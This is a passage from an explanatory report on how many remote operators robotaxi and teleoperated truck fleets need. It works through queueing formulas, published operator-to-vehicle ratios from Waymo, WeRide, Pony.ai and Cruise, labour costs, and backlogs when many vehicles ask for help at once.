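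Moving work to another site helps only if people there have time to do it. Suppose a company divides its operators equally among four sites and loses one. If operators had been busy 60 per cent of the time, those remaining are now busy 80 per cent of the time. If they had been busy 75 per cent of the time, they are now fully occupied, and requests pile up until more staff log on. Zoox can also reduce the workload by making fewer robotaxis available if necessary, and it tracks how busy its operators are across its centres.

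Certification also limits which sites can back each other up. Waymo's Event Response Team works only from the United States, so at best one American site can cover for the other when a vehicle crashes.

If the connection fails, Motional's cars bring themselves to a controlled stop, Nuro's are programmed to come to a safe state, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office argues that these stops show how much the vehicles depend on timely information from operators. Motional describes its stops as a precaution that also helps it keep track of its fleet. A stop shows that the company is unwilling to let the car carry on without a connection to an operator, but not that the car was unable to drive safely without help. A network failure can therefore halt a service even if every vehicle is working.

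### Keeping distractions off the floor

An operator waiting for a request has little to do and may be tempted to use a phone. Schrank and colleagues cite the 2016 rail crash at Bad Aibling in Bavaria as a warning. Twelve people died when two trains collided on a single-track line after a train controller had been playing a game on his phone.

Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor. May Mobility requires staff to keep phones out of sight and reach, and it blocks web browsing and video streaming on their workstations. Its operators sit in a separate area with noise-dampening materials. Aurora also limits irrelevant conversation in what it calls a "sanitized" workspace. Tesla's letter mentions no phone ban but describes software that detects when an operator is inattentive or distracted.

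## How many operators a fleet needs

A centre whose operators answer requests has the same staffing problem as a call centre. Requests arrive at irregular intervals and each occupies an operator for a while, so the manager has to put enough operators on duty to keep the wait short without leaving most of them idle. Call centres use a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) applied it to driverless cars.

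### The workload

The calculation starts from the arrival rate, which is the number of vehicles on the road multiplied by the requests each one sends per hour. Multiplying this rate by the handling time gives the offered load.

In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 vehicles on the road, each vehicle sends one request an hour, and each request takes an operator 60 seconds. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, so the offered load is 1,000 / 60, or about 16.7 operators.

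The offered load sets the minimum number of operators. Sixteen operators can do 960 minutes of work an hour, so they fall 40 requests further behind every hour while the demand lasts. Seventeen can just keep up, but their occupancy would be 98 per cent, and requests arrive unevenly. The fleet sends 16.7 requests a minute on average, but 12 in one minute and 21 in another would be quite ordinary. Operators can't use idle time from a quiet minute to answer requests in a busy one, so a queue forms in the busy minutes and takes a long time to clear.

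### The Erlang C formula

Erlang's formula gives the probability that every operator is busy when a request arrives. Here *m* is the number of operators on duty, *T* is the average handling time and *a* is the offered load.

Suppose that *n* requests are in the centre, either being handled or waiting in the queue. Each arrival raises *n* by one, and each completed request lowers it by one. Requests finish at a rate of *n*/*T* until all *m* operators are busy, and then at *m*/*T* however long the queue is. Over a long period, the number of requests rises from *n* − 1 to *n* as often as it falls from *n* to *n* − 1. Having *n* requests is therefore *a*/*n* times as likely as having *n* − 1 if *n* is at most *m*, and *a*/*m* times as likely if *n* is greater than *m*.

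Adding up the states with a free operator gives a weight *S*, and adding up the states without one gives a weight *Q*:

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

Q = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

The probability of having to wait is then

C = Q/(S + Q)

and the mean wait, averaged over all requests including those that an operator answers at once, is

W = C × T/(m − a)

Requests that have to queue wait *T*/(*m* − *a*) on average, where *m* − *a* is the spare capacity, meaning the number of operators beyond the offered load. Halving the spare capacity doubles this wait.

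The formula rests on several assumptions, and remote assistance strains most of them.

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Real demand varies over the day, and one closed road can stop many cars at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, drop the assumption of single arrivals and model requests that come in batches.
- Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every request took exactly 60 seconds, the waits would be roughly half as long. If an occasional crash tied up an operator for half an hour, they would be longer.
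- Any free operator can take any request. At Waymo this holds only within a certification level.
- Nobody gives up. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an operator replies, which shortens the queue.
- The fleet is large enough that the vehicles already waiting make no difference to the rate at which new requests arrive.

### The same fleet with more or fewer people

For the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the formula gives these results.

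| Operators on duty | Occupancy | Share of requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Requests an hour that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 163 s | 650 |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 30 s | 176 |
| 19 | 88% | 48% | 12 s | 47 |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 6 s | 12 |
| 22 | 76% | 15% | under 2 s | fewer than 1 |

Adding an eighteenth operator cuts the mean wait by more than two minutes, while adding the last two in the table cuts it by about four seconds in total. The right number of operators depends on how much harm a wait does. A car paused at the kerb can wait half a minute without much harm, but a car blocking a fire engine can't.

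An average wait can hide long ones. With 18 operators the average is 30 seconds, but 176 vehicles an hour would still wait for more than a minute. For this reason call centres usually set a target for the share of calls they answer within a time limit. Goodall gives 80 per cent within 20 seconds as typical. In this example, 20 operators would answer 89 per cent of calls within 20 seconds, while 19 would just miss the target at 78 per cent.

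High occupancy also leaves little room for error in the forecast. If the fleet sends 10 per cent more requests than the manager expected, the offered load rises to 18.3, and 18 operators can never catch up. With 20 operators the mean wait rises from 6 to 22 seconds, and with 22 it rises from under 2 seconds to about 5. Handling times that run 10 per cent over, which is only six seconds a request, have about the same effect, as would two people out of 20 taking a break together. A manager who looks only at occupancy will think a centre at 93 per cent is well run and one at 76 per cent is wasteful, although only the second could absorb an ordinary bad hour.

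### Why one large pool beats two small ones

Suppose the company splits the same fleet between two separate centres, each with 500 vehicles and 10 operators. Each operator is still busy 83 per cent of the time, but the mean wait rises from 6 seconds to about 18, and the share of requests that wait rises from 34 to 49 per cent. Waits are longer because vehicles sometimes queue at one centre while an operator at the other is idle, which can't happen in a single pool. Each centre needs an eleventh operator to bring the mean wait back to around 6 or 7 seconds.

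The gain from pooling grows with fleet size because random variation grows more slowly than the load. If requests are independent, the number of operators needed at any moment varies around the offered load with a standard deviation equal to the load's square root. This is about 4 for a load of 16.7, or a quarter of the load, and about 13 for a fleet ten times larger, or 8 per cent of the load. The larger fleet therefore needs fewer than ten times as many operators. By the Erlang C formula, 173 operators would keep the mean wait for 10,000 vehicles at about 5 seconds, while ten separate centres of 20 would use 200 operators and average 6 seconds.

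This is a good reason to route requests from every city to a common pool, as Waymo does across its four sites. Certification works against pooling because it divides a centre into several smaller groups, each of which can run short of operators on its own.

The larger pool has less room for a rise in requests. Those 173 operators are busy 96 per cent of the time, so a rise of just 4 per cent would make the queue grow without limit, whereas 20 operators serving 1,000 vehicles could handle a rise of almost 20 per cent. Pooling evens out random variation from minute to minute, but not an error in the forecast or a storm that affects every city in the pool. A company that uses all of the efficiency gain to cut staff ends up more exposed to both.

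### All the driving in the United States

Goodall used the same formula to estimate how many operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. Most of the work was determining the formula's inputs.

Goodall first estimated the number of vehicles on the road at the busiest time by taking the distance Americans drove in 2017, raising it by 10 per cent to represent a Friday, and spreading it over the hours of the day in each state's time zone. Dividing by an average speed of 45 km/h gave 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the peak hour of a 12-hour day shift, and 17.7 million in the peak hour of the night shift.

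No company had published how often its cars request help, so Goodall instead used how often test vehicles left automated mode, either because of a failure or because the test driver took over. California required companies to report these disengagements. Waymo's cars averaged 17,847 kilometres between disengagements in 2018, or one every 397 hours at 45 km/h. The time needed to handle each request was also unknown, so Goodall tried one, five and ten minutes.

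Finally, the model needs a limit on how often requests can arrive when all operators are busy. Goodall thought the call-centre standard too lax for vehicles that might be in danger, and instead used the rate at which airline pilots become incapacitated in flight, about 0.02 per 100,000 pilot-hours. With one request every 397 hours, this allows about one request in 11,000 to arrive when no operator is free.

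The estimate was 4,074 operators if each request takes a minute, 19,072 if it takes five and 37,538 if it takes ten. These figures are for total staff, since Goodall added the two shifts and doubled the sum to allow for days off. In the five-minute case, about 5,600 people would be on duty during the day. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) later compared the full 19,072 with the 147,000 vehicles on Boston's roads at an average moment, to show that operators could not drive a whole city's cars at once. Counting only the people on duty, there would be more than three times as many vehicles per operator.

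Even a strict limit on waiting adds little to this estimate, because such a large pool of operators is very efficient. In the five-minute case the offered load is about 5,300 operators by day and 3,700 by night. Doubling the sum gives roughly 18,000, so the limit on waiting accounts for only about 6 per cent of the estimate. Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raised the number of operators by only 6.3 per cent.

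Spare operators make up a large share of the staff for a smaller fleet, as another of Goodall's estimates shows. With the same request rate and five-minute handling, all of Uber's trips worldwide in 2018 would have needed 208 operators, with 52 on duty at a time. The offered load was enough to keep about 28 operators busy, so nearly half of those on duty would be there to keep the risk of waiting low.

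The national result depends mainly on the request rate, which Goodall had to take from other sources, and it ranges from a few thousand jobs to several million. If each vehicle makes one request per hour and each request takes five minutes, the same model gives a requirement of 7.2 million operators, more than the 4.4 million people who worked as drivers in the United States when Goodall wrote.

The borrowed rate of one request every 397 hours is probably too low. Goodall notes that a car may ask for help in situations where no test driver would have intervened, and that Waymo tested on slow city streets, where 17,847 kilometres takes far longer than 397 hours. The second point would make requests rarer per hour, but the first looks much more important, because Waymo's cars now send requests about chores, and even when they could confidently proceed. If all 3,000 of its cars in February 2026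 had been driving and each had sent a request every 397 hours, operators would have received between seven and eight an hour. At five minutes each, those requests would have kept less than one person busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty. Some of them were there to handle crashes or as a margin, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

In the model, even a very large pool has little spare capacity. Goodall added a million vehicles to the night-time peak to represent people fleeing an attack. This raised traffic by less than 6 per cent, but the share of requests that had to wait rose from one in 11,000 to 57 per cent. The waits stayed short. Goodall reports an average of 8 seconds for queued vehicles, but the paper's formula averages over all requests, so those that queued would have waited about 14 seconds. The scenario is mild, because it assumes that each fleeing car asks for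 help no more often than usual.

### When an operator drives the whole trip

The number of operators a fleet needs is very different when they drive vehicles remotely for entire journeys, because each request then takes hours. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated such a service in the Dutch province of South Holland. They used an existing model of the region's freight traffic, calibrated on truck diaries, and assumed that 1 per cent of its daily tours (1,244) had no driver on board.

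In the simulation, a truck requests an operator when it has finished loading or unloading, and joins a queue if nobody is free. The operator spends up to three minutes taking over, drives the truck to its next stop, and is then free to take another. After four and a half hours of driving, the operator has to rest for 45 minutes, as European truck drivers do. Madadi and colleagues varied the number of operators per truck, the takeover time, the length of the working day and its starting hour. They ran each of the 360 resulting scenarios five times.

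With a nine-hour shift and 0.6 operators per truck, nothing ran late. With 0.5, the trucks had covered more than 95 per cent of their planned distance by the time ordinary drivers would have finished, and the average wait was under 10 minutes. With 0.3, trucks that had to queue waited an average of 85 minutes each time, and all the tours together took 86 per cent longer than with ordinary drivers.

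The offered load explains most of this without a simulation. An average tour lasted 7.4 hours, and the truck was moving for 3.7 of them, so each truck needs an operator half the time. That is an offered load of 0.5 operators per truck. A ratio of 0.6 operators per truck leaves some slack, 0.5 leaves none, and 0.3 can't cover the work within the day. The Erlang C formula would predict a queue that grows without limit at 0.5, but the simulated queue stayed short because a waiting truck sends no further requests and because the day ends.

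Over a 24-hour day, 250 operators served 800 trucks with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. Part of this improvement comes from spreading out peak demand. Madadi and colleagues note that longer idle periods also lower the average waits.

They estimated that labour costs would fall by 40 per cent with 0.6 operators per truck and by 47 per cent with 0.5, after allowing for the longer day. These estimates cover only wages, and leave out the cost of idle trucks and loading docks and the work drivers do when they are not driving, such as looking after the cargo and dealing with customers. Somebody has to do that work, and at the loading dock it falls in the hours that the simulation treats as free.

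South Holland would need 500 operators for 1,000 trucks, compared with 20 for 1,000 robotaxis in the earlier example. Longer handling times account for nearly all of the difference.

### When operators keep watch

Both models so far assume that a vehicle calls for help and any free operator responds. When each operator instead monitors a fixed group of vehicles, the usual model comes from robotics.

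In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, described the problem with two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. One robot takes up the fraction *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of a person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction. Jacob Crandall, with Goodrich, Olsen and others, used it in this form:

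Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out, or number of vehicles one operator can handle, is ten. While the operator deals with one vehicle, the other nine run by themselves.

The fan-out formula gives the offered load in another form. A car from the fleet of 1,000 drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, which gives a fan-out of 60. Dividing 1,000 by 60 gives 16.7 operators again. The formula therefore describes an operator who is busy every second and whose vehicles never need help at the same time. This makes fan-out an upper limit on vehicles per operator that no real centre can reach.

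Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and colleagues corrected for this in work on drones by adding a waiting time (*WT*):

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle waits mainly because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of what the vehicle is doing and has not yet noticed that it needs help. If a vehicle in the ten-vehicle example spends 30 seconds in each kind of waiting, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5, and a fleet of 1,000 needs about 180 people on duty instead of 100.

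Erlang C leaves out the second kind of waiting because it assumes that a request joins the queue the moment a vehicle needs help. The corrected formula is therefore the better guide to monitoring, but it is harder to use for planning. Waiting time depends on how many vehicles each person has, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. Planners first have to measure waiting time in trials with people or simulate it, as researchers have done with drone operators. The formula also counts a vehicle's waiting as operator time, even though an operator can help one vehicle while another waits. The result is best read as the number of vehicles a person can look after before delays become unacceptable.

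Giving each operator a fixed group of cars also loses the benefit of pooling. If each of the 20 operators in the robotaxi example handled only their own 50 cars, the Erlang C formula would give a mean wait of 5 minutes, against 6 seconds in the common pool. The true figure would be nearer 3 minutes, because cars already waiting don't send new requests, which matters in a group of only 50. That is still about thirty times the pooled wait, with the same staff and workload.

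### Which model fits which centre

Erlang C suits a centre where vehicles reliably detect when they need help and can keep themselves safe while they wait, and any qualified operator can respond. Waymo's description of its service fits this fairly well. Fan-out suits a centre where each operator watches particular vehicles, either because the law or the company requires it or because the vehicles are not trusted to request help.

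Many centres will fall between these cases. If operators had to keep watching after they answered, as Shi and colleagues want, and this increased the time in the example from 60 seconds to 120, the offered load would double to 33.3 and the centre would need 39 operators to keep the mean wait near 5 seconds. A rule about what operators do after answering can therefore change the number of operators needed as much as doubling the fleet would.

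### The numbers that companies keep back

Outsiders can't run any of these calculations for a real fleet, because the companies that replied to Markey did not disclose their request rates. Waymo records its requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, according to McNamara's letter, but it treats this data and its ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets. McNamara argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. That may be right, but the request rate is still one of the two quantities needed to calculate the offered load. Interiano, replying for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies".

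The number of operators needed also depends on handling time, about which companies have said little beyond Waymo's "seconds". If the 1,000 requests an hour in the example took 10 seconds each, four operators would be enough to keep the mean wait under 4 seconds. When each request took a minute, 20 operators were needed to bring the mean wait down to 6 seconds. Companies clearly have the data, since Waymo and Motional both judge their operators partly on speed. Motional counts both the time operators take to connect to a request and the time they take to resolve it.

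Requests that resolve themselves make the estimate even harder. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 requests resolve themselves and the other 200 each take an operator one minute. If the 800 resolve before an operator opens them, the offered load is 3.3 operators. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each of the 800 before it resolves, the load is 7.8.

The staffing figure Waymo did publish can't fill these gaps, because it is consistent with very different request rates. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 operators could handle at most 8,400 an hour. Waymo's cars were covering four million miles a week at the time, or about 23,800 an hour. That would mean a request every three miles if the operators were always busy, or every 28 miles if they were busy a tenth of the time.

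## How many vehicles each operator covers

Robotaxi companies rarely publish how often their vehicles request help, but several have published how many vehicles each operator covers, usually to show investors that their software needs less help than before. Each company chooses which vehicles and which people to count, and few explain their choice.

### Waymo's 70 operators

Waymo kept its remote staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Earlier that month, Futurism reported, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had declined to tell a congressional hearing how many remote staff it employed. On 17 February, Waymo announced that it had 70 operators on duty, a figure that includes its Event Response Team. For a fleet of 3,000, that is about 43 vehicles per operator.

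The number of operators on duty at any time is smaller than the number employed. Keeping 70 desks staffed day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays, sick leave and training. Waymo would then have 43 vehicles per operator on duty but only about ten per operator employed. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, published in September 2026, mistakenly gave the on-duty figure of 70 as the number Waymo employs.

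Press coverage up to early October 2026 contains no count of Waymo's operators newer than February's 70. The fleet has since grown by a thousand cars to about 4,000. Waymo has probably hired more operators over that time, so dividing the current fleet by 70, which gives 57 vehicles per operator, is not a reliable estimate.

The February figures put an upper limit on how much help each car gets. If the 70 operators were never idle, they could give each of the 3,000 vehicles 84 seconds of help an hour. Their work would total 705,600 minutes a week. Waymo's cars made over 400,000 trips and drove over four million miles a week at the time, so the limit is 106 seconds a trip, or about 11 seconds a mile.

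The real amount must be lower, because a centre needs spare capacity. At an illustrative occupancy of 60 per cent, each vehicle would get 50 seconds an hour and each trip about a minute. Some of that time also goes to the Event Response Team's work after crashes. The limit can't be converted into a number of requests, since 50 seconds could cover one difficult request or ten easy ones.

The limit is low, but it bears on online theories, mentioned by Futurism, that Waymo's cars are not autonomous at all. A person driving a car remotely would spend 3,600 seconds an hour on it, so 70 people could drive only 70 cars at a time.

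### What other companies have reported

| Company | Vehicles per operator | When and where | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 43 | February 2026, whole fleet | Company's count of operators on duty and its fleet size |
| WeRide | 40, up from 10 in 2024 | End of 2025, China | Company's earnings call |
| WeRide | 3 | Early 2026, Saudi Arabia | Newsletter, repeated in the trade press |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Early 2026 | Newsletter, repeated in the trade press |
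| Baidu | about 3 | 2024, Wuhan | Press reports |
| Cruise | 15 to 20 | November 2023, United States | Company's statement to CNBC |

WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi developer, has the best-documented figure after Waymo's. In the transcript of its March 2026 earnings call (WeRide, 2026), chief executive Tony Han said the remote-assistance ratio had improved from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40. He was describing operations in China, where the company had more than 800 robotaxis in its commercial and testing fleet. Han did not define the ratio, but if it covers the whole fleet and counts only people on duty, 40 vehicles each would mean about 20 operators.

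The ratios of 3 vehicles per operator for WeRide in Saudi Arabia and 20 for Pony.ai, another Chinese company, come from Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, which took them from the newsletter *AV Market Strategist*. They are weaker evidence than a company's own statement.

Pony.ai has published a different number that is easy to mistake for a remote-assistance ratio. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said the company needs only three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations. He was answering a question that mentioned remote assistance, but his examples were about depots, where the cars park and find chargers by themselves. At 20 vehicles per operator, 100 cars would need five remote operators, so either Lou left them out of his count or the ratio is out of date. He also said the remote-assistance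 ratio had improved significantly, but gave no number.

Press reports in 2024 gave about three cars per remote operator for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, but that figure is a poor guide to its staffing in 2026. Cruise's disclosure is also old, but it is more useful because it included the workload. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote on the Hacker News forum in November 2023 that operators were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The company told CNBC that a car typically needed help every four to five miles. At 15 to 20 cars per operator, Vogt's percentages mean that operators would have been busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

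### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

Elektroniktidningen concluded that WeRide had reached Waymo's level, though it acknowledged that the two services differ in many details. In a report by Longport, an investor news service, Wang Haojun of Pony.ai named the remote-assistance ratio and the size of the operation as the two keys to running driverless cars at scale. A company that always counts the same way can learn a lot by tracking its own ratio over time, but comparisons between companies are much less reliable.

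Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per operator includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair. Herger's (2026) blog post *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* counted about 200 Waymo vehicles at a single depot at 2:30 on a Wednesday afternoon. According to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Waymo does not disclose how many of its vehicles are in service, but the distance they drive allows a rough estimate. If the cars average 15 mph including stops, four million miles a week puts about 1,600 on the road at once, or 23 per operator. At 20 mph, about 1,200 are on the road, or 17 per operator. WeRide has not said whether its figure of 40 includes parked cars.

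Operators also have more to do when each car drives further. In March, Han said that WeRide's Chinese robotaxis averaged 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres each, or 75 paid kilometres. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles (300 kilometres) a day, including empty driving. Each of Waymo's 70 desks therefore supported about 13,000 kilometres of driving a day, while a WeRide desk supported 3,000 paid kilometres. Even if WeRide's cars drove as far empty as with passengers, Waymo's figure would be more than twice WeRide's.

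How WeRide compares with Waymo depends on the unit and the month. The gap is narrower when measured in trips, at about 820 a day per desk at Waymo and 600 at WeRide. WeRide later reported over 21 rides a day per vehicle in China for the second quarter of 2026. If each desk still covered 40 vehicles, that would be at least 840 rides a day per desk, slightly more than Waymo had in February.

Coverage also depends on what operators are allowed to do. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions can cover many more cars than someone who sometimes has to drive one, as Tesla's operators may. In Waymo's letter to Markey, McNamara claimed that other American and Chinese companies use remote driving, though he did not name them. A company can also raise its ratio of vehicles to operators by letting operators do less and sending field workers out more often, which would make the centre look efficient without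 reducing the total work.

Local conditions may explain much of the difference between WeRide's 40 vehicles per operator in China and 3 in Saudi Arabia. WeRide launched commercial rides in Riyadh only in the last quarter of 2025. A new service has few cars, and somebody has to be on duty even if none of them needs help. In some places regulators also set the ratio. A small, heavily staffed launch can sharply lower a company's average. For example, a company with 800 cars at 40 per operator needs 20 operators on duty. Adding 60 cars at three per operator doubles the staff to 40 and lowers the overall ratio to 21.5, even though the ratio in the original cities is still 40.

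### The rates that companies withhold

The ratio of vehicles to operators does not show whether a centre has enough people unless the workload is also known. Waymo had 43 vehicles per operator in February. If each vehicle needed 20 seconds of help an hour, operators were busy 24 per cent of the time. If each needed 70 seconds, they were busy 83 per cent of the time.

The request rate would distinguish them, but none of the seven companies gave Markey its rate. McNamara argued that such data would give competitors insight into Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans. He also withheld Waymo's operator-to-vehicle ratios, although the same letter gave the figures of 70 operators and 3,000 vehicles. Presumably Waymo wants to protect the ratios it plans for each city and hour, from which competitors could learn much more than from the worldwide average.

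Tesla didn't answer the question about frequency. Nuro wrote that publishing the details Markey requested could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy, but it is hard to see how an average number of requests per mile could do either. May Mobility objected that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could be misleading.

May Mobility's objection is partly valid, because a cautious car that asks for help early sends more requests than an overconfident one and may well be safer. Publishing the rate for each type of request and average handling times would solve much of the problem. Cruise's figures from 2023 were crude, but good enough to estimate how busy its operators were.

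### What a higher ratio saves

The cost of remote staff per vehicle-hour is an operator's hourly cost divided by the number of vehicles they cover. Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour, close to the $29 an hour that Jalopnik reports a contractor earns at a Waymo depot.

| Vehicles per operator | Operator cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 |
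| 40 | $0.75 |
| 80 | $0.38 |

Raising the number of vehicles per operator from three to ten saves $7 per vehicle-hour, while raising it from 40 to 80 saves 37 cents. Real costs will differ, since employers also pay taxes and benefits, and about half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines, where wages are much lower. But the savings shrink in the same proportion at any wage.

At the assumed $30 an hour, all of Waymo's operators in February cost about $353,000 a week, or 88 cents a trip. Keeping thirty more on duty would have lowered the ratio from 43 vehicles per operator to 30 and added 38 cents a trip. A company in this position can afford plenty of extra operators for bad hours. Vogt wrote in 2023 that Cruise already needed remote assistance so infrequently that reducing it much further would save little money.

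The ratio matters more where fares are low. Han said WeRide charged about 2 yuan per kilometre in China, so a car making 15 trips of 5 kilometres a day would bring in 150 yuan. A car in service for 16 hours a day uses 1.6 hours of operator time at ten vehicles per operator and 0.4 hours at 40. At an assumed 40 yuan an hour, the cost of that time falls from 64 yuan to 16, or from 43 per cent of fares to 11 per cent. The saving is large, though Han's claim that the new ratio made labour cost "marginal" seems a little optimistic.

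Jennifer Li, WeRide's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the total cost of owning and running a robotaxi in China fell by as much as 38 per cent in 2025. She named the improved ratio and cheaper vehicle parts as the two main reasons, but did not say how much each contributed.

### The people the ratio leaves out

Dividing an operator's wage by 40 vehicles understates the labour a driverless fleet needs, according to two George Washington University studies that Salvador (2026) describes in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. For a 2026 paper in *Systems Engineering*, Leah Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston combined government data on occupations with direct observations, interviews and archival material to trace what happens to a taxi driver's tasks after automation. Some tasks are spread among several jobs, while others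 merge into a new or larger one. Companies also create jobs to support the automated system. The paper does not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

In 2024, Kaplan, Helveston and Lola Nurullaeva modelled how replacing taxis with robotaxis would affect frontline jobs, using observations of commercial services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. They estimated that it would cut these jobs by 57 to 76 per cent, leaving 24 to 43 of every 100, and that the remaining jobs would pay better on average. If remote operators with 40 vehicles each were the only staff, two or three jobs would be left. Unless the models assumed far fewer vehicles per operator than companies now report, most of the remaining jobs must be outside the centre, in cleaning, charging, maintenance, field response and customer support. The results depend on the staffing ratios that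 the researchers assumed.

Waymo's depots, for example, have about 70 workers each, according to Jalopnik, which drew on an interview in the *Bay Area Current* with a worker employed by the contractor Transdev. If the depot that Herger filmed is typical, that is about one worker for every three cars, or roughly one on duty for every 12 cars when spread over round-the-clock shifts. Pony.ai claims one for every 33, which may or may not count only the people on shift. Leaving out these workers can make a large difference. Cruise reported one remote operator for every 15 to 20 cars, and in the same month *The New York Times* reported that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per car.

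Some of the labour comes from people the companies don't employ. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a rider who was still asleep in a Waymo nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended. An operator tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door. Companies also pay gig workers to close doors that riders leave open.

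Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months in the city, according to Roger Patterson, one of their commanders. Dispatchers have to treat a call as a possible heart attack if the operator can't tell whether the rider is breathing, but only about 3 per cent of these riders went to hospital. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving by responding to such calls. About one call every three days is a small burden for a city the size of Austin, but it will grow with the number of rides unless companies find another way to wake people up.

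## When many vehicles ask for help at once

The staffing calculation for the fleet of 1,000 vehicles assumed that requests arrive independently. But a power cut or network failure gives hundreds of vehicles the same problem at about the same time. The Erlang C formula doesn't account for this, so a centre with plenty of staff according to the formula can still build up a queue that lasts for hours.

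### How a backlog builds

In the example, the fleet sends 16.7 requests a minute, each takes a minute to handle, and 20 operators keep the mean wait at 6 seconds. Suppose a blackout doubles the requests to 33.3 a minute. The operators can clear only 20 a minute, so the queue grows by 13.3 a minute, and after 15 minutes about 200 vehicles are waiting. The next vehicle to join will wait about ten minutes.

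If requests were independent, the fleet would send 250 in an average quarter of an hour, give or take about 16, and would essentially never reach the 500 that the blackout produces.

Even if the power returns after 15 minutes and requests fall back to normal, the operators need another hour to catch up, because they can clear only 3.3 more requests a minute than arrive. Over those 75 minutes, 1,500 vehicles ask for help and wait five minutes on average. A centre with 17 operators, the minimum for the normal load, would need about twelve hours to catch up.

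A stuck vehicle sends no further requests, which this arithmetic does not take into account. Allowing for that, about 150 vehicles would be waiting after 15 minutes. If the blackout continued, the queue would level off at about 400 vehicles, because the other 600 would send only 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can handle. On a real street, stuck vehicles may also get in the way of others and create new requests.

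### Staffing for batches

Daw and colleagues worked out how many operators a centre needs when tasks arrive in batches. They modelled an experimental method called look-ahead assistance, in which a car that predicts trouble sends its current state to the centre, and a computer simulates many ways the scene could develop. A different operator responds to each simulated scene, so the car receives a set of answers before it needs one. A single car's request therefore creates hundreds of short tasks at once.

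The staffing calculation uses the same assumptions as Erlang C about the timing of requests, handling times and waiting. The batch size and the number of operators then grow together, with the ratio between them, *c*, held fixed. When batches are very large, each one adds a large amount of work at once. While there are more requests than operators, everybody is busy and the workload falls at a constant rate. After that, more and more operators become idle and the remaining workload falls more slowly.

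The planner picks the smallest ratio *c* that keeps the chance of finding every operator busy below some limit. Daw and colleagues found that this ratio doesn't depend on batch size when batches are large. Doubling the batch size therefore doubles the number of operators needed, whereas doubling the number of requests raises it by less. In their figures for peak-hour traffic, drivers in Los Angeles cover about 2.1 times as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but Los Angeles would need only 1.8 times as many operators. They also show that a planner who treats batches only as a higher arrival rate will always hire too few people.

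Their example of a New York taxi fleet shows how large the difference can be. They assume that each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year, 63 per cent of them in the evening shift, and asks for help once every 5,205 miles, the rate at which Cruise's test cars disengaged in San Francisco in 2018. They also assume that each task takes a minute, and they allow all operators to be busy at once no more than 0.1 per cent of the time. When tasks arrive in batches of about 500, the centre needs up to one operator per taxi for a fleet of 1,000, and fewer than one per taxi for larger fleets.

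If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, those 1,000 taxis send only about two requests an hour, and the tasks would keep 16 people busy on average. If the same tasks arrived one at a time, Erlang C would require about 31 operators. Nearly all the staff beyond those 31 are there to cover the few minutes after each request.

Daw and colleagues suggest that rapid bursts of requests may behave much like batches, but they leave this for future work. If they are right, a planner has to know how many vehicles a single event can stop, as well as how often vehicles stop on an average day. Suppose a blackout leads 300 vehicles to ask for help within seconds, and each request takes an operator one minute. Twenty operators with no other work would need 15 minutes to handle them all, and 40 would need 7.5.

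A large fleet loses much of its pooling advantage in an event like a blackout, because a company with ten times as many cars in the same city should expect about ten times as many to stop. Sharing operators between cities still helps, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect cars in Phoenix.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

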